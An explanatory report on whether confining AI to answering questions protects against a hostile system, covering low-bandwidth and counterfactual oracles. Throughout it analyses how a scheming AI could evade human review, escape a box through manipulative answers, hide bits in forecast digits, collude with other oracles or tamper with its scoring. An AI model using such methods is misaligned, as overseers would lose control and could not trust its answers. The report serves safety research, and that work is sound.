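# Does keeping AI answers separate from AI actions protect against a hostile system, or only against mistakes?

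## Mistakes, optimized outputs, and the steps between answering and acting

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system meant to affect the world only by answering questions. The person who asked decides what to do with the answer. An agent can itself run commands on a computer, spend money or drive a vehicle. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum about AI and rationality, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle". Computer scientists also use the word for something different, an imaginary black box that solves some mathematical problem in a single step.

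An oracle is attractive because a person can read a wrong answer, doubt it and discard it before it causes a disaster. Developers can restrict the system further by allowing it only a yes or a no, or only the items on a fixed list, or by sending every answer to a reviewer first. Such restrictions fairly clearly help against a system that makes mistakes, but it is much less clear that they help against one that chooses its answers for their effect on the people who receive them. Much of the disagreement about oracles is over this second case.

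### Why an answer counts as an action

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". On this definition, answering is a way of acting, and the only one the oracle has. If someone asks which of two drugs to take and then takes the one the system names, the system's output determines which drug enters their blood, much as if a machine had injected it.

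Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), an early essay against the proposal, makes two arguments. First, even if engineers seal the AI in a box from which only text can emerge, people will read that text, and people "are not secure systems". Even other humans often manage to manipulate them. Second, to pick a correct and useful reply out of all the possible strings of text, a system has to search hard and decide what to learn and how to think along the way. So it has something like a goal, even if its users think of it as a reference book. The LessWrong entry adds that a system with the goal of answering correctly has a use for more computing power and might try to get it from outside the box.

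Yudkowsky's argument establishes that producing a good answer takes strong search, but not what the search is for. A route planner, for example, searches hard without representing the driver's mood. An oracle might search for the true answer or for the answer that will make the reader do something in particular, and a single reply can look the same in both cases.

Even an honest answer from a well-meaning system can change the outcome it describes. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem, which is called performativity. If an oracle forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors who read the forecast may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail.

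Their game theory also includes a case in which advice does harm because someone else expects it. A defender can guess which of two equally likely situations holds, or decline to guess, while an attacker picks one of two moves. Without an AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker makes the move that works best against a cautious opponent, and the defender's payoff is 3. If an AI that shares the defender's aims can privately tell the defender which situation holds, the attacker anticipates this and switches to the other move. The defender then guesses correctly every time but gets only 2, so accurate advice from a loyal AI has left the defender worse off.

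One could try to remove every effect of the AI except the effect of its answer. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), a paper on systems that change as little as possible, gives a mathematical version of this. X is the event that the AI runs, O is the message it sends, and V is a coarse description of how the world turns out. A separate device sends random messages, so there is a tiny chance that O appears even though the AI never ran. The AI's penalty is the largest gap, over all outcomes V, between P(V | X, O) and P(V | not X, O). Both probabilities assume the same message, so the message's consequences cancel out, and the penalty falls on anything else the AI might do, such as expanding its own reach. As the paper explains, this confines the risk to the message but does not make the message safe.

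### A difference of degree

Even if every output has effects, answering may still differ from acting. On one view, which this report calls graded separation, the difference is a matter of degree. It depends on how much a system's output can change and how many independent checks, by people or programs, could stop those changes.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's conclusion fits this view. They write that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Mattsson and colleagues cite the same paper for the bleaker point that isolation offers little guarantee if the AI is misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with those of its users. The two statements are compatible because an oracle can be safer than an unrestricted AI and still offer little guarantee of safety.

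How separate an AI's answers are from actions depends on the whole setup around it. Someone could ask an oracle how far to turn a car's steering wheel, feed the reply to a motor, and repeat this every tenth of a second. The car would then be driving itself, even though the oracle only answers questions.

More separation also makes a system less useful. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay observed that an oracle's advice is itself an actuator (the part of a machine that moves things), and that an AI with weaker actuators can do less for its owners. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the extreme example of a system that only reports whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. Such a system might well be safe to build, but the entry identifies no way to "save the world" with it.

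### From an unread output to direct action

One can put the possible arrangements in a rough order, from the most separated to the least.

1. An unread output. The system writes an answer and a program erases it before anybody looks. Its content influences no one. The computer still draws current and gives off heat, and Yudkowsky is right that no physical machine has literally zero effect on its surroundings.
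2. One bit. The system may answer only yes or no.
3. A choice from a list. People write out all the permitted answers beforehand and the system picks one.
4. A machine-checked answer. The system may write at length, but an ordinary program rejects everything that fails a formal test, for instance a supposed proof with a gap in it.
5. Reviewed free text. The system writes whatever it likes, and a person decides whether to use it.
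6. A plan carried out by people. The output is a series of instructions, and human hands do the work.
7. Direct action. The system's output goes straight to a bank account, a server or a motor.

The order is rough because two quantities change along it. One is the number of different outputs the system can produce. Engineers count this in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a list of 1,024 answers amounts to 10 bits. A page of 3,000 characters, even if it uses only 26 letters and the space, has room for about 14,000 bits. Most such pages would be gibberish, but there are still more sensible ones than people could read in advance. The other quantity is how hard it is for an output to get past the checks between it and the world. A machine-checked proof may run to a million symbols, far more than a choice from a list, but the program that checks it can't be emotionally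 manipulated. However, the program can test only what its designers wrote down. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) warns that even an oracle confined to one narrow domain could give answers that are hard to verify, and could pursue intricate plans through them without the user's knowledge.

Twenty yes-or-no questions give the system 1,048,576 possible sequences of replies, so limiting each answer does little unless the number of questions is also limited. One remedy in the same paper is to reset the oracle after every question, which is meant to prevent it from manipulating its users over a long series of answers.

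Three safeguards recur along this scale. A bandwidth limit caps the number of different answers a system can give. Indirection places a person or another system between an output and its effect on the world. In human review, a person decides whether to accept or reject an output before anyone uses it. Indirection and review often occur together, but a technician who mixes chemicals from an AI's recipe without understanding it provides only indirection. People still disagree about how much protection a person gives by carrying out a plan that they cannot fully judge.

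### Accident, selection and scheming

An AI might recommend doses to a hospital pharmacist, who approves or rejects each one. A harmful recommendation might appear for at least three reasons.

An accidental error is a wrong or harmful output that nothing selected for its effect or its ability to pass a check. For example, the system might misplace a decimal point in a dose. The error is as likely to be obvious as subtle, and an attentive pharmacist will catch most errors of this kind.

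Or suppose that during training, pharmacists tended to approve recommendations that cited a clinical guideline, so the system learned to attach a citation to every dose, whether or not the guideline supports it. This is a selected error, which persists because training or search favoured outputs that pass a check, without any intent to deceive.

A system is scheming when it appears to cooperate but chooses its outputs to advance a hidden goal of its own. It might give excellent advice for months so that the pharmacist stops checking, and then use that trust for something the hospital never wanted.

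A bandwidth limit can work the same way against all of these sources of harm. If people have made sure that no permitted answer leads to more harm than they can tolerate, they have a worst-case bound, which holds whichever answer the system chooses, and for whatever reason. Oracles restricted to a short list of answers are meant to provide this kind of bound. Human review instead offers a good chance of catching harm, and that chance can vary greatly with the source of the harm.

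### A reviewer who misses one harmful output in twenty

In an invented example, one output in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer who reads every output misses 5% of the harmful ones. If the errors are accidental, the two rates multiply, giving 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. Over a million outputs, the reviewer lets through about 50 harmful ones, compared with 1,000 if there were no review.

Now suppose the system is scheming and can predict exactly which outputs this reviewer would miss. It can compose 60 harmful candidates in private and submit one that it predicts will pass. The reviewer still misses only one harmful output in twenty, so if the candidates are independent, the chance that the reviewer would catch all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The system therefore has about a 95% chance of finding a candidate that will pass review.

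A better reviewer may not help much against a scheming system. If the miss rate falls from 5% to 1%, accidental harm passes only once in 100,000 outputs. But the scheming system needs about 300 candidates instead of 60 to have the same 95% chance of finding one the reviewer will miss, and that may take very little extra effort.

The result depends partly on the assumption of independence. If the 60 candidates are all variants of one idea, the reviewer may catch them all or miss them all, and the system's chance stays near 5%. The assumption can also overstate the reviewer's reliability. Reviewers tend to have specific blind spots, such as errors buried in long appendices, and a system that can target such a blind spot needs only one candidate to get past the reviewer.

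If a hostile system cannot predict the reviewer, it cannot tell which harmful outputs would pass review. Its first attempt succeeds 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the reviewer catches it and the developers learn that the system is hostile. This is still far worse than the accidental case, because the system attempts harm on purpose rather than once in a thousand outputs, but the review provides real protection. That protection is lost if the developers merely reject the bad output and ask again, because sixty attempts without consequences give the system the same 95% chance of success that private search gave it.

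Most real cases would presumably fall between perfect prediction of the reviewer and none. Suppose the reviewer would miss 5% of the system's candidate outputs, and the system predicts correctly nine times in ten, both for outputs the reviewer would miss and for those the reviewer would catch. The system would then mark 14% of candidates as safe to submit, and about 32% of those (0.045 out of 0.14) would pass review.

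Selected error shows that knowledge of the check can do damage even when the system intends no harm. In the example of the million outputs, suppose that the developers train the system on the reviewer's verdicts. The reviewer catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful outputs, and training makes outputs of those kinds rarer. The reviewer approves the other 50, so training leaves their kinds alone or makes them more common. After enough rounds, a reviewer who at first caught 95% of the harmful outputs catches almost none of those that remain, so the review records show few harmful outputs even though some are still being approved. The total may still be small, though it will grow if harmful outputs win approval more easily than honest ones do.

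The loss of protection depends on what the system knows about the check as well as on its intent. A scheming system will probably fail at its first attempt if it cannot predict its reviewer. Even a system with no hidden goal can get past a reviewer if training has adapted it to that reviewer's habits.

Developers can partly control how well the system can predict its reviewers. Suppose ten reviewers share the work, each with a 5% miss rate and different blind spots. The system can predict what each of them will miss, but not which of them will read a given output. The best of its 60 candidate outputs will typically get past two or three of the ten, so its chance of success falls from about 95% to between 20% and 30%. If all ten were trained the same way and miss the same things, the chance returns to about 95%.

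## Oracles limited to a short list of answers

A reviewer who reads a finished answer may be reading something that the system picked because this reviewer would approve it. If people write out all the permitted answers beforehand, the system never gets to compose anything for them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, develop this idea into what they call a low-bandwidth oracle. (Their paper also describes an oracle that earns reward only for answers nobody reads.)

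### A system that wants to get out

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the system is perfectly boxed, so it can affect the world only through its answers, but that it is arbitrarily intelligent and its goal is to escape. It might get out through bribery, blackmail or feigned benevolence, or by giving an answer whose consequences eventually lead someone to release it. They chose this worst case because nobody knows how capable or persuasive future systems will be, and a design that is safe here should also be safe in easier cases.

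Their model is a small Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices in which each action leads from one state to another and may earn a reward. Someone has just asked a question, and the oracle picks one output from o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and e. The ordinary outputs end the episode. The output e frees the oracle and earns it the highest possible reward, strictly more than any other outcome. An oracle that maximizes its reward will therefore choose e. Raising the reward for honest answers doesn't help, because by assumption escape always earns more.

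The low-bandwidth oracle must instead choose from a list L = {l₁, l₂, …, lₘ}, and people have made sure that nothing on the list leads to escape. The oracle would still prefer e but has no way to send it. It settles for whichever permitted answer earns the most, and the designers can arrange for that to be the useful one. For example, L might be a list of companies, and the question might be which company's shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

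R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company at the end of the week. With 32 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the fifth best earns 27/31 (about 0.87), and naming the worst earns 0.

### What the list guarantees

The list sets the worst-case bound described earlier. A single answer can do no more harm than the most harmful answer on the list.

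Suppose that 31 of 32 permitted answers are harmless and the other does 100 units of harm. A broken oracle that answers at random does about 3 units of harm on average, while a scheming oracle picks the harmful answer and does 100. If people find that answer and remove it, neither oracle does any harm. The system's intent stops mattering only to the extent that people have removed the harmful answers from the list.

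The guarantee depends on whether people can recognize a safe list. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the permitted answers as "known or strongly suspected to be safe", and they call it highly unlikely, rather than impossible, that a yes or a no would free the oracle. They also model escape as the only harm. A list of drugs might give the oracle no way to escape and still include one that would kill the patient.

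To allow more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permitting every message shorter than K. This saves people from reading each item, but it seems much less reliable, because the danger of a message depends on what its readers will do with it. "Yes" is a single bit, but it is dangerous if the question was whether to connect the oracle to the internet. People would therefore have to estimate K again for every question.

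Reading each item works well for short lists. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that one item in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer misses 5% of the harmful ones. The chance that a harmful item remains after review is about 0.16% for a list of 32 items and about 5% for 1,024. On a list of a million, about 50 harmful items remain, and a scheming oracle needs only one. If people wrote the items, the reviewer has one advantage over someone who reviews finished answers, because nobody has tuned the items to this reviewer's blind spots.

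Long lists are tempting, though. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, gives the example of choosing among a million research projects on AI safety. The oracle names a team, and the funder supports both that team and another picked at random. After a year, the oracle earns its reward if the funder judges that the team it named did better. A choice among a million teams conveys about 20 bits of information. Vetting the list by spending five minutes on what each team might do with the money would take about 40 years of full-time work.

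Even a short list can contain a disaster that only the oracle can see. A commenter under the contest imagined that a hostile AI is about to appear and that one of the listed courses of action would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle will recommend a different course, which looks harmless and ordinarily would be. The bound still holds, but the people who approved the list have badly underestimated H, the harm of its worst item. They can estimate H only from what they know, and they are consulting the oracle because it knows more.

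### Why two safe lists may not combine safely

Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs 10 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle has 32 permitted answers, so together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, though people have vetted only the 64 separate answers.

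A cleaning firm might ask one oracle which product to use on a floor and another which to use straight afterwards. Bleach is on one list and an ammonia cleaner on the other. Each product is safe by itself, but together they give off poisonous gas. If this is the only dangerous pair, oracles answering at random will produce it once in 1,024 times on average, while two oracles that are both trying to produce it can do so every time.

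According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, the two-oracle arrangement is safe if people can verify the first half of the answer by itself. They run the first oracle, check its half, pay its reward and shut it down before they start the second. If people can check only the complete answer, both oracles have yet to be rewarded when somebody reads the combined message, and both gain if that message frees them. If the oracles are copies of one system, they may not need to communicate, because each may be able to work out what the other would say.

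### Twenty questions

An oracle that answers a series of questions might give answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together, just as several oracles that answer one question each might. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require an episodic reward, one that depends only on the current question.

Twenty yes-or-no answers can select among about a million courses of action, and people who choose each question based on the last answer never look at most of them. A company might ask whether to expand, then whether to do it abroad, then whether to buy a rival or build a plant, and after 17 more answers it might own a factory in a country it had not considered before. Its managers would have seen only 20 of the 1,048,575 questions that they might have asked, depending on the answers.

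If each answer can do at most h units of harm and the harms add up, 20 answers can do at most 20h. This limit fails when the answers interact, as the bleach and the ammonia do.

Episodic reward tries to remove the motive but leaves the opportunity in place. Under Armstrong's post *Oracle paper*, which announced the design, a reader asked whether this just assumes that the AI will play nice. Armstrong replied that people choose the oracle's utility function (the measure of what it tries to achieve), so in theory they can make it episodic, and they can also train the oracle episodically. This is a good answer for a system that pursues the goal its designers gave it. But a scheming system has a different goal, and nothing guarantees that it ends with the current question. In the discussion of the contest, one participant asked for an argument about which systems training will actually produce,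 rather than about which behaviour would earn the most reward.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers protects against a scheming system for a single question, if people have vetted the list well. Over a long series of questions, the protection depends either on the system's goal or on people having vetted the combinations of answers.

Resetting the oracle after every question may not be enough, because the next question often reveals earlier answers. If a manager asks whether to build the new plant abroad, a fresh copy of the oracle can infer that the company has decided to expand, and it may arrive at the same plan as its predecessor. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, an essay on getting useful work from an untrusted system, suggests that people commit in advance to which question will follow each answer. With five yes-or-no questions, they would have to write at most 31 questions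 and examine 32 outcomes, which is feasible. With twenty, there would be about a million outcomes. Committing in advance may also rule out the questions that people most need to ask.

### Could a yes-or-no oracle deliver a whole plan?

According to an informal argument, even an oracle limited to yes and no could threaten humanity's survival. The oracle answers correctly until people trust it, and by then it has worked out a procedure that would achieve its own goal. Any finite procedure corresponds to a string of zeros and ones, which the oracle can convey if people ask "Is the first bit 1?", "Is the second bit 1?" and so on. So the oracle can eventually lead people to carry out the procedure.

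The argument is weakest on the questions, because it's hard to see why anybody would ask them. A series of yes-or-no answers about drugs and bridges becomes a computer program only if someone decides to read it as one. The argument shows that the answers could carry the plan, but not that people would decode or follow it.

However, someone who wants a harmful program could have the oracle write it out one bit at a time through yes-or-no answers. A kilobyte takes 8,000 answers, so a script asking one question a second would finish in a little over two hours. *Pivotal acts* recommends a similar procedure for good ends, in which people ask whether a solution exists that begins with a certain string, then lengthen the string and ask again until they have the whole design. In that proposal, a program also checks every answer, a protection that a plain yes-or-no oracle lacks.

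Another objection is that the argument doesn't explain why the oracle would have any goal beyond giving the right answer. The usual reply is that, as with computing power, easier questions would help an oracle be right, so it has a reason to steer its users toward them. Designers might remove that reason with an episodic reward, but this again raises the question of whether the system's real goal is episodic.

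Despite all of this, I think an oracle that answers ordinary questions can still steer people among the plans their own questions lead to, though this is a weaker claim.

Some of those plans may be bad, but there are far fewer of them than possible programs, and people can narrow them further by choosing their questions carefully.

### Limits on hostile programs in computer security

Computer scientists studied how to restrict the output of untrusted programs long before anyone proposed a low-bandwidth oracle. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to its owner. He wanted to confine "an arbitrary program", including one built to leak. Such a program might encode data in the bill, which its owner must receive. Restricting the bill's form reduces this leak to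 between a few bits and a few tens of bits. The program might also signal to another program by varying how heavily it loads the computer. Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything that goes into these channels. Where that would take too many resources, he suggested capping their capacity.

An oracle may have similar hidden channels. Suppose it can say only yes or no, but can do so at any second within a minute. It then has 120 distinguishable replies, which can carry nearly 7 bits instead of 1. To close this channel, a separate program has to release every answer at a fixed time. The oracle may also be able to stay silent, and *Pivotal acts* raises the worry that a system could steer its users by withholding answers it could have given. People who vet a list should therefore ask what they would do if no answer came.

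The US Department of Defense (1985) gave figures for such limits in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly called the Orange Book. The book's glossary defines a Trojan horse as a useful program with hidden functions that exploit the access rights of whoever runs it, so the department clearly had hostile software in mind. It considered a hidden channel of more than 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepted channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, but wanted administrators to be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

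These limits apply to the rate of a leak, and a slow channel can still carry a short secret. The standard US government cipher of the time used 56-bit keys, so a program that leaked one bit per second could reveal a key in about a minute. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give a more extreme example, in which the first bit takes one tick to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero. By the usual definition the channel has no capacity, yet it can carry a 4-bit message in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang propose that engineers also consider how long the sensitive message is, how accurately it arrives and how much time it takes. Armstrong and O'Rourke's K reflects a similar concern with the shortest message that can do damage.

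The precedent shows that bandwidth limits can make sense against a hostile program, but the comparison is imperfect. A leak generally gets worse as more bits escape, but the harm from an oracle's answer need not grow with its length. A wrong "yes" can do more damage than a long, harmless answer. A low limit on an oracle helps mainly by keeping the number of answers small enough for people to vet.

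### Wrong answers from a safe list

Limiting an oracle to short answers does not make those answers correct. If it misjudges one medical case in ten, it may do so whether it writes an essay or says only yes or no. The short answer can make the mistake harder to catch, because an essay might reveal a misplaced decimal point, while a mistaken yes looks the same as a correct one. Lampson observed that a customer whose program gives incorrect results at least has the results as evidence. Someone who acts on an oracle's yes may have no evidence of the mistake until the patient becomes ill. A longer answer that explains its reasoning can therefore protect better against accidental error than a yes or no, provided that someone competent reads it.

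Accidental errors also build up over a series of questions. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that 20 answers are all right is only about 12%. Users can instead put each question to three systems and take the majority answer, which is right about 97% of the time if the systems err independently. Majority voting helps much less if the same flaw in training misled all three systems, and three scheming copies could agree on the wrong answer.

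Training can select for errors even when every item on the list has passed inspection. A low-bandwidth oracle's answer can make itself true, as a forecast of a bank failure can. Suppose developers train an oracle to name the share that will rise most, and its announcements raise the share prices of small companies more than those of large ones. Training will then favour naming small companies, whatever their prospects. Investors who follow the oracle's advice end up with overpriced shares, even though it has no hidden goal.

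To avoid this, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list and require that

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where each side picks out the answer o′ on the list with the highest expected reward. In words, the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent must still be the best when it speaks. A question about tomorrow's rainfall easily meets this condition. A question about share prices may meet it while only a few small investors are listening, and stop meeting it once the oracle has a large following.

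## Oracles rewarded only for answers that nobody reads

An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts has an incentive to make them come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes this incentive by rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. Unlike the low-bandwidth oracle, it can write answers of any length.

It works as follows.

1. A person asks about a quantity F that will have a definite value later, such as a company's profit next year.
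2. The oracle writes down an answer, o.
3. A random device, which the oracle can neither predict nor influence, decides whether to hide the answer from people. It might do so once in 100 questions. Hiding an answer in this way is an erasure event.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, no person ever reads the answer. A program stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

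If the operators always shut the oracle down before reading its answer and never scored anything, it would have no reason to manipulate them, but also no reason to give a useful answer. The erasures give it a reason to be useful.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) represents the design as a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. With an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the world and another from the world to the reward, so the oracle can gain by using its answer to change the world. When people read a counterfactual oracle's answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads to the reward. When the answer is erased unread, the world still affects the reward, but the answer no longer affects the world. The oracle therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to change the world through its answer.

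### Why an honest forecast earns the most

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

E is the erasure event, and I_E equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the highest average score by stating the expected value of F (the probability-weighted average of its possible values). A common choice is S(F, o) = −(F − o)², which penalizes the square of the error.

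The oracle cannot change how often erasures happen, so all it can do is raise its average score in the cases where one does. Let μ be the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Writing 𝔼 for an expected value and Var for the variance, which measures how widely F is spread around μ, the average score is

𝔼(−(F − o)² | E) = −Var(F | E) − (μ − o)².

The oracle can't affect the variance, because nobody reacts to its answer after an erasure. It can only shrink the other term, which is zero when o = μ. If a company is equally likely to earn 4 or 8, an answer of 6 is always off by 2, so its average squared error is 4. An answer of 8 is exactly right half the time and off by 4 the other half, so its average squared error is 8.

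Many other rules would also work. For any strictly convex function g, a curve that bends upwards throughout, Armstrong and O'Rourke give the rule S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). Its average value is the height, at μ, of the tangent to the curve at o. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except where they touch, so the oracle again does best with o = μ.

The oracle gains nothing by writing a message that would persuade people to free it, because it earns no reward if they read the message, and an unread message can't persuade anyone. However, the scoring program must still be able to find out the correct answer after the oracle's answer has been erased. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment even though nobody has seen the oracle's answer.

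### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to predict a company's profit when told which company it was. The network learned only from erasures, the rounds in which nobody read its prediction. In those rounds, company number i earns 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people do read the prediction, investors and customers react, and the company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever the network predicted.

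The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read. Company 20, for example, earns 6 if the prediction is unread, so the trained network predicts 6. If people read that prediction, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, which is 1.8 more than predicted. More training won't correct this error, because the network gets no feedback on the predictions people read.

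Suppose the developers had instead scored the predictions that people read, again by squared error. The network predicts 6, and the profit is 7.8. Training moves the prediction up to 7.8, which raises the profit to 8.88, and the next prediction of 8.88 raises it to about 9.53. The process converges where the prediction equals the profit it produces, o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives o = 10.5. The forecast is then exactly right, but only because people believed it. Training alone would lead the network to this self-fulfilling prediction, even though a network this simple has no representation of investors and no plan to influence them.

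A prediction of this kind is self-fulfilling, and mathematicians call a value like 10.5 a fixed point. Some questions have several. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine a question where forecasting either "80% A, 20% B" or "30% A, 70% B" would make that forecast exactly right. Under squared error, the average penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the first forecast and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second, so an oracle that maximizes its score would announce the first, whether or not A is good for anyone. They worry that such choices could lead to worlds in which people are dead or have lost control, since human life is fairly chaotic and those worlds may be the most predictable.

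### Accuracy about a world in which nobody listened

The counterfactual oracle gains no reward by steering people towards a fixed point, but its answers are no more accurate about what happens when people read them. For company 20, its answer is off by 1.8, while the manipulative oracle's is exactly right.

This matters more to someone who wants to bet on the profit than to someone who wants a warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop coming true once they act on them. A forecast that a flood will kill 1,000 people if nobody hears the forecast is what a city needs, even if the city then evacuates everyone and nobody dies.

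The design helps most against errors that training rewards, because readers' reactions never enter the training. Flaws in the scoring program can still affect what the oracle learns. If the program takes profits from a news feed that overstates them, the oracle will learn to predict the overstated profits.

The design offers no such protection against accidental errors, which the reader still has to notice. Developers can use the erased answers as a fair sample to estimate how often the oracle is wrong, but the sample may be small. With 10,000 questions and one erasure in 100, the program scores about 100 answers. If one answer in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, there is about a 90% chance that none of those 100 does.

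### If training produces a different goal

The argument so far assumes that the oracle wants the reward its designers chose. But developers who train a neural network choose its reward, not its goal. Training adjusts the network until its answers score well, and systems with quite different goals might all give such answers.

Rubi and Johannes compare an oracle that tries to make each forecast accurate with one that tries to maximize its total accuracy over every question it will ever answer. The two behave identically as long as their answers don't affect which questions come next. Once people use the answers, the second oracle has an incentive to distort some of them so that people will ask it more questions, and easier ones. This applies to a counterfactual oracle too. Its forecasts describe a world in which nobody reads them, but it may know that somebody probably will.

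A scheming oracle might want to be released, for instance. Suppose a manipulative answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it released if somebody reads it, and 1 in 100 answers is erased before anyone can. Let c be the score the oracle loses if its manipulative answer is erased, and v the value it places on release. Manipulation then lowers its expected score by 0.01 × c and gives it an expected benefit of 0.99 × 0.001 × v, so it is worthwhile if v is more than about ten times c. For an oracle that wants only the reward, v is zero and manipulation is never worthwhile.

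The erasures would also do little to expose such an oracle. In 99 cases out of 100, the manipulative answer reaches its reader without being scored. In the remaining case, a program scores the erased answer and records one poor forecast in a long run of good ones.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, an essay that restates the design in machine learning terms, gives a reason to expect better. Any answer might turn out to be the one used to train the oracle, so the oracle cannot behave well only during training. A goal that leads to worse forecasts should therefore lower its score in a fair sample of cases, and training should weaken that goal.

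Rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads protects against other goals only if pursuing them lowers its score. If the oracle gives a forecast to twelve decimal places, altering the last nine changes the forecast by less than 0.001 and adds less than a millionth to its average squared error. Those nine digits can carry about 30 bits of hidden message. Rounding the forecast would close this channel, but a longer answer in ordinary prose has many others.

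Participants in the discussion under the essay disagreed about whether training would produce a goal that extends beyond the current question. One described a learning rule that leaves a system unchanged if it succeeds at the current task and scrambles it completely if it fails. The rule is applied to one task at a time, yet the systems that survive longest are those whose behaviour helps them succeed at later tasks. Gradient descent, the usual method, makes small changes that improve the current score, so it ought to discourage a system from sacrificing that score for later gains. The reply was that training may find systems that plan ahead more easily, and that these may keep planning past a boundary that exists only in the training procedure. Rubi and Johannes think it at least plausible that training yields an oracle whose goal is limited to the current question, but they know of no way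 to guarantee this or test for it.

Alex Turner raised the related objection that the scoring program runs on a physical machine, so an oracle that wants a high score might tamper with it. One answer is that a simple program that compares a stored number with the truth is much harder to manipulate than a person. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the oracle is trying to be accurate or to make the program report a high score. Oracles with either aim would act the same way until tampering became possible.

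The proposal also doesn't specify some details of the training. Zero is a perfect score under squared error, so an oracle that also learned from the zero rewards would receive a perfect score for 99 answers in 100, whatever it said. Developers can avoid this by leaving those answers out of training, as the experiment did. An oracle that could influence the random device would also have a reason to prevent erasures, since every erasure risks a penalty.

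Holtman specifies more of the system. In his version, people always see the answer, and the erasure happens only in a model of the world that the oracle uses for planning. The designers write the goal into the planner, which picks the answer that best predicts what would happen if the screen stayed blank, and machine learning supplies only the model. This narrows the gap between reward and goal if the learned part only predicts. However, without real erasures, the system never observes how people behave in front of a blank screen and has to guess. Holtman suggests that it could learn instead from occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would.

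### When other oracles are answering

Even an oracle with exactly the intended goal can produce self-fulfilling predictions if it isn't the only one. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the effect of the other's, which people will probably read.

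Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the fictional company 20, and when one forecast is erased, people act on the other. Each oracle's best forecast is then 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's. This holds for both only when each forecasts 10.5, the same number that the manipulative oracle reached alone. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid users to ask a second oracle after an erasure. If the two firms shared one random device that erased both forecasts together, the answer would return to 6, but every oracle that people might consult would have to share the device.

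Oracles might also cooperate on purpose. A counterfactual oracle's reward doesn't depend on what happens when people read its answer, so it can use that answer to help another oracle. It might include a design for a hostile AI that would give the other oracle a perfect score, expecting the other to do the same for it. When one oracle's answer is erased, people are usually reading the other's, so each can receive the perfect score the other arranged. Like two copies of a low-bandwidth oracle, they may not need to communicate to do this.

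One reply is that an oracle which considers only what its own answer causes has no reason to offer this favour. But if the other oracle is certain to send its harmful message anyway, the hostile AI can make a harmful answer earn the first oracle its best score too. One proposed remedy is for the oracle to assume that its own answer will be blank, work out what the other oracles would do in that case, and then choose its forecast. An oracle that hoped for a favour in return would have nothing to gain, but one that sends its message regardless could still do harm. Developers would also have to ensure that training produced an oracle that reasons this way.

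### Forecasts shaped by a future hostile AI

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* warns that a hostile agent might one day control the data used to score an oracle, which could corrupt the oracle's answers even if it pursues only its reward. Suppose people ask for the price of a commodity in ten years, and that in the world where nobody reads the forecast, a hostile AI takes over before then. It could set the price to a number that encodes instructions for building the AI. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would forecast that number, and in the far more common case where the answer isn't erased, people would read it today.

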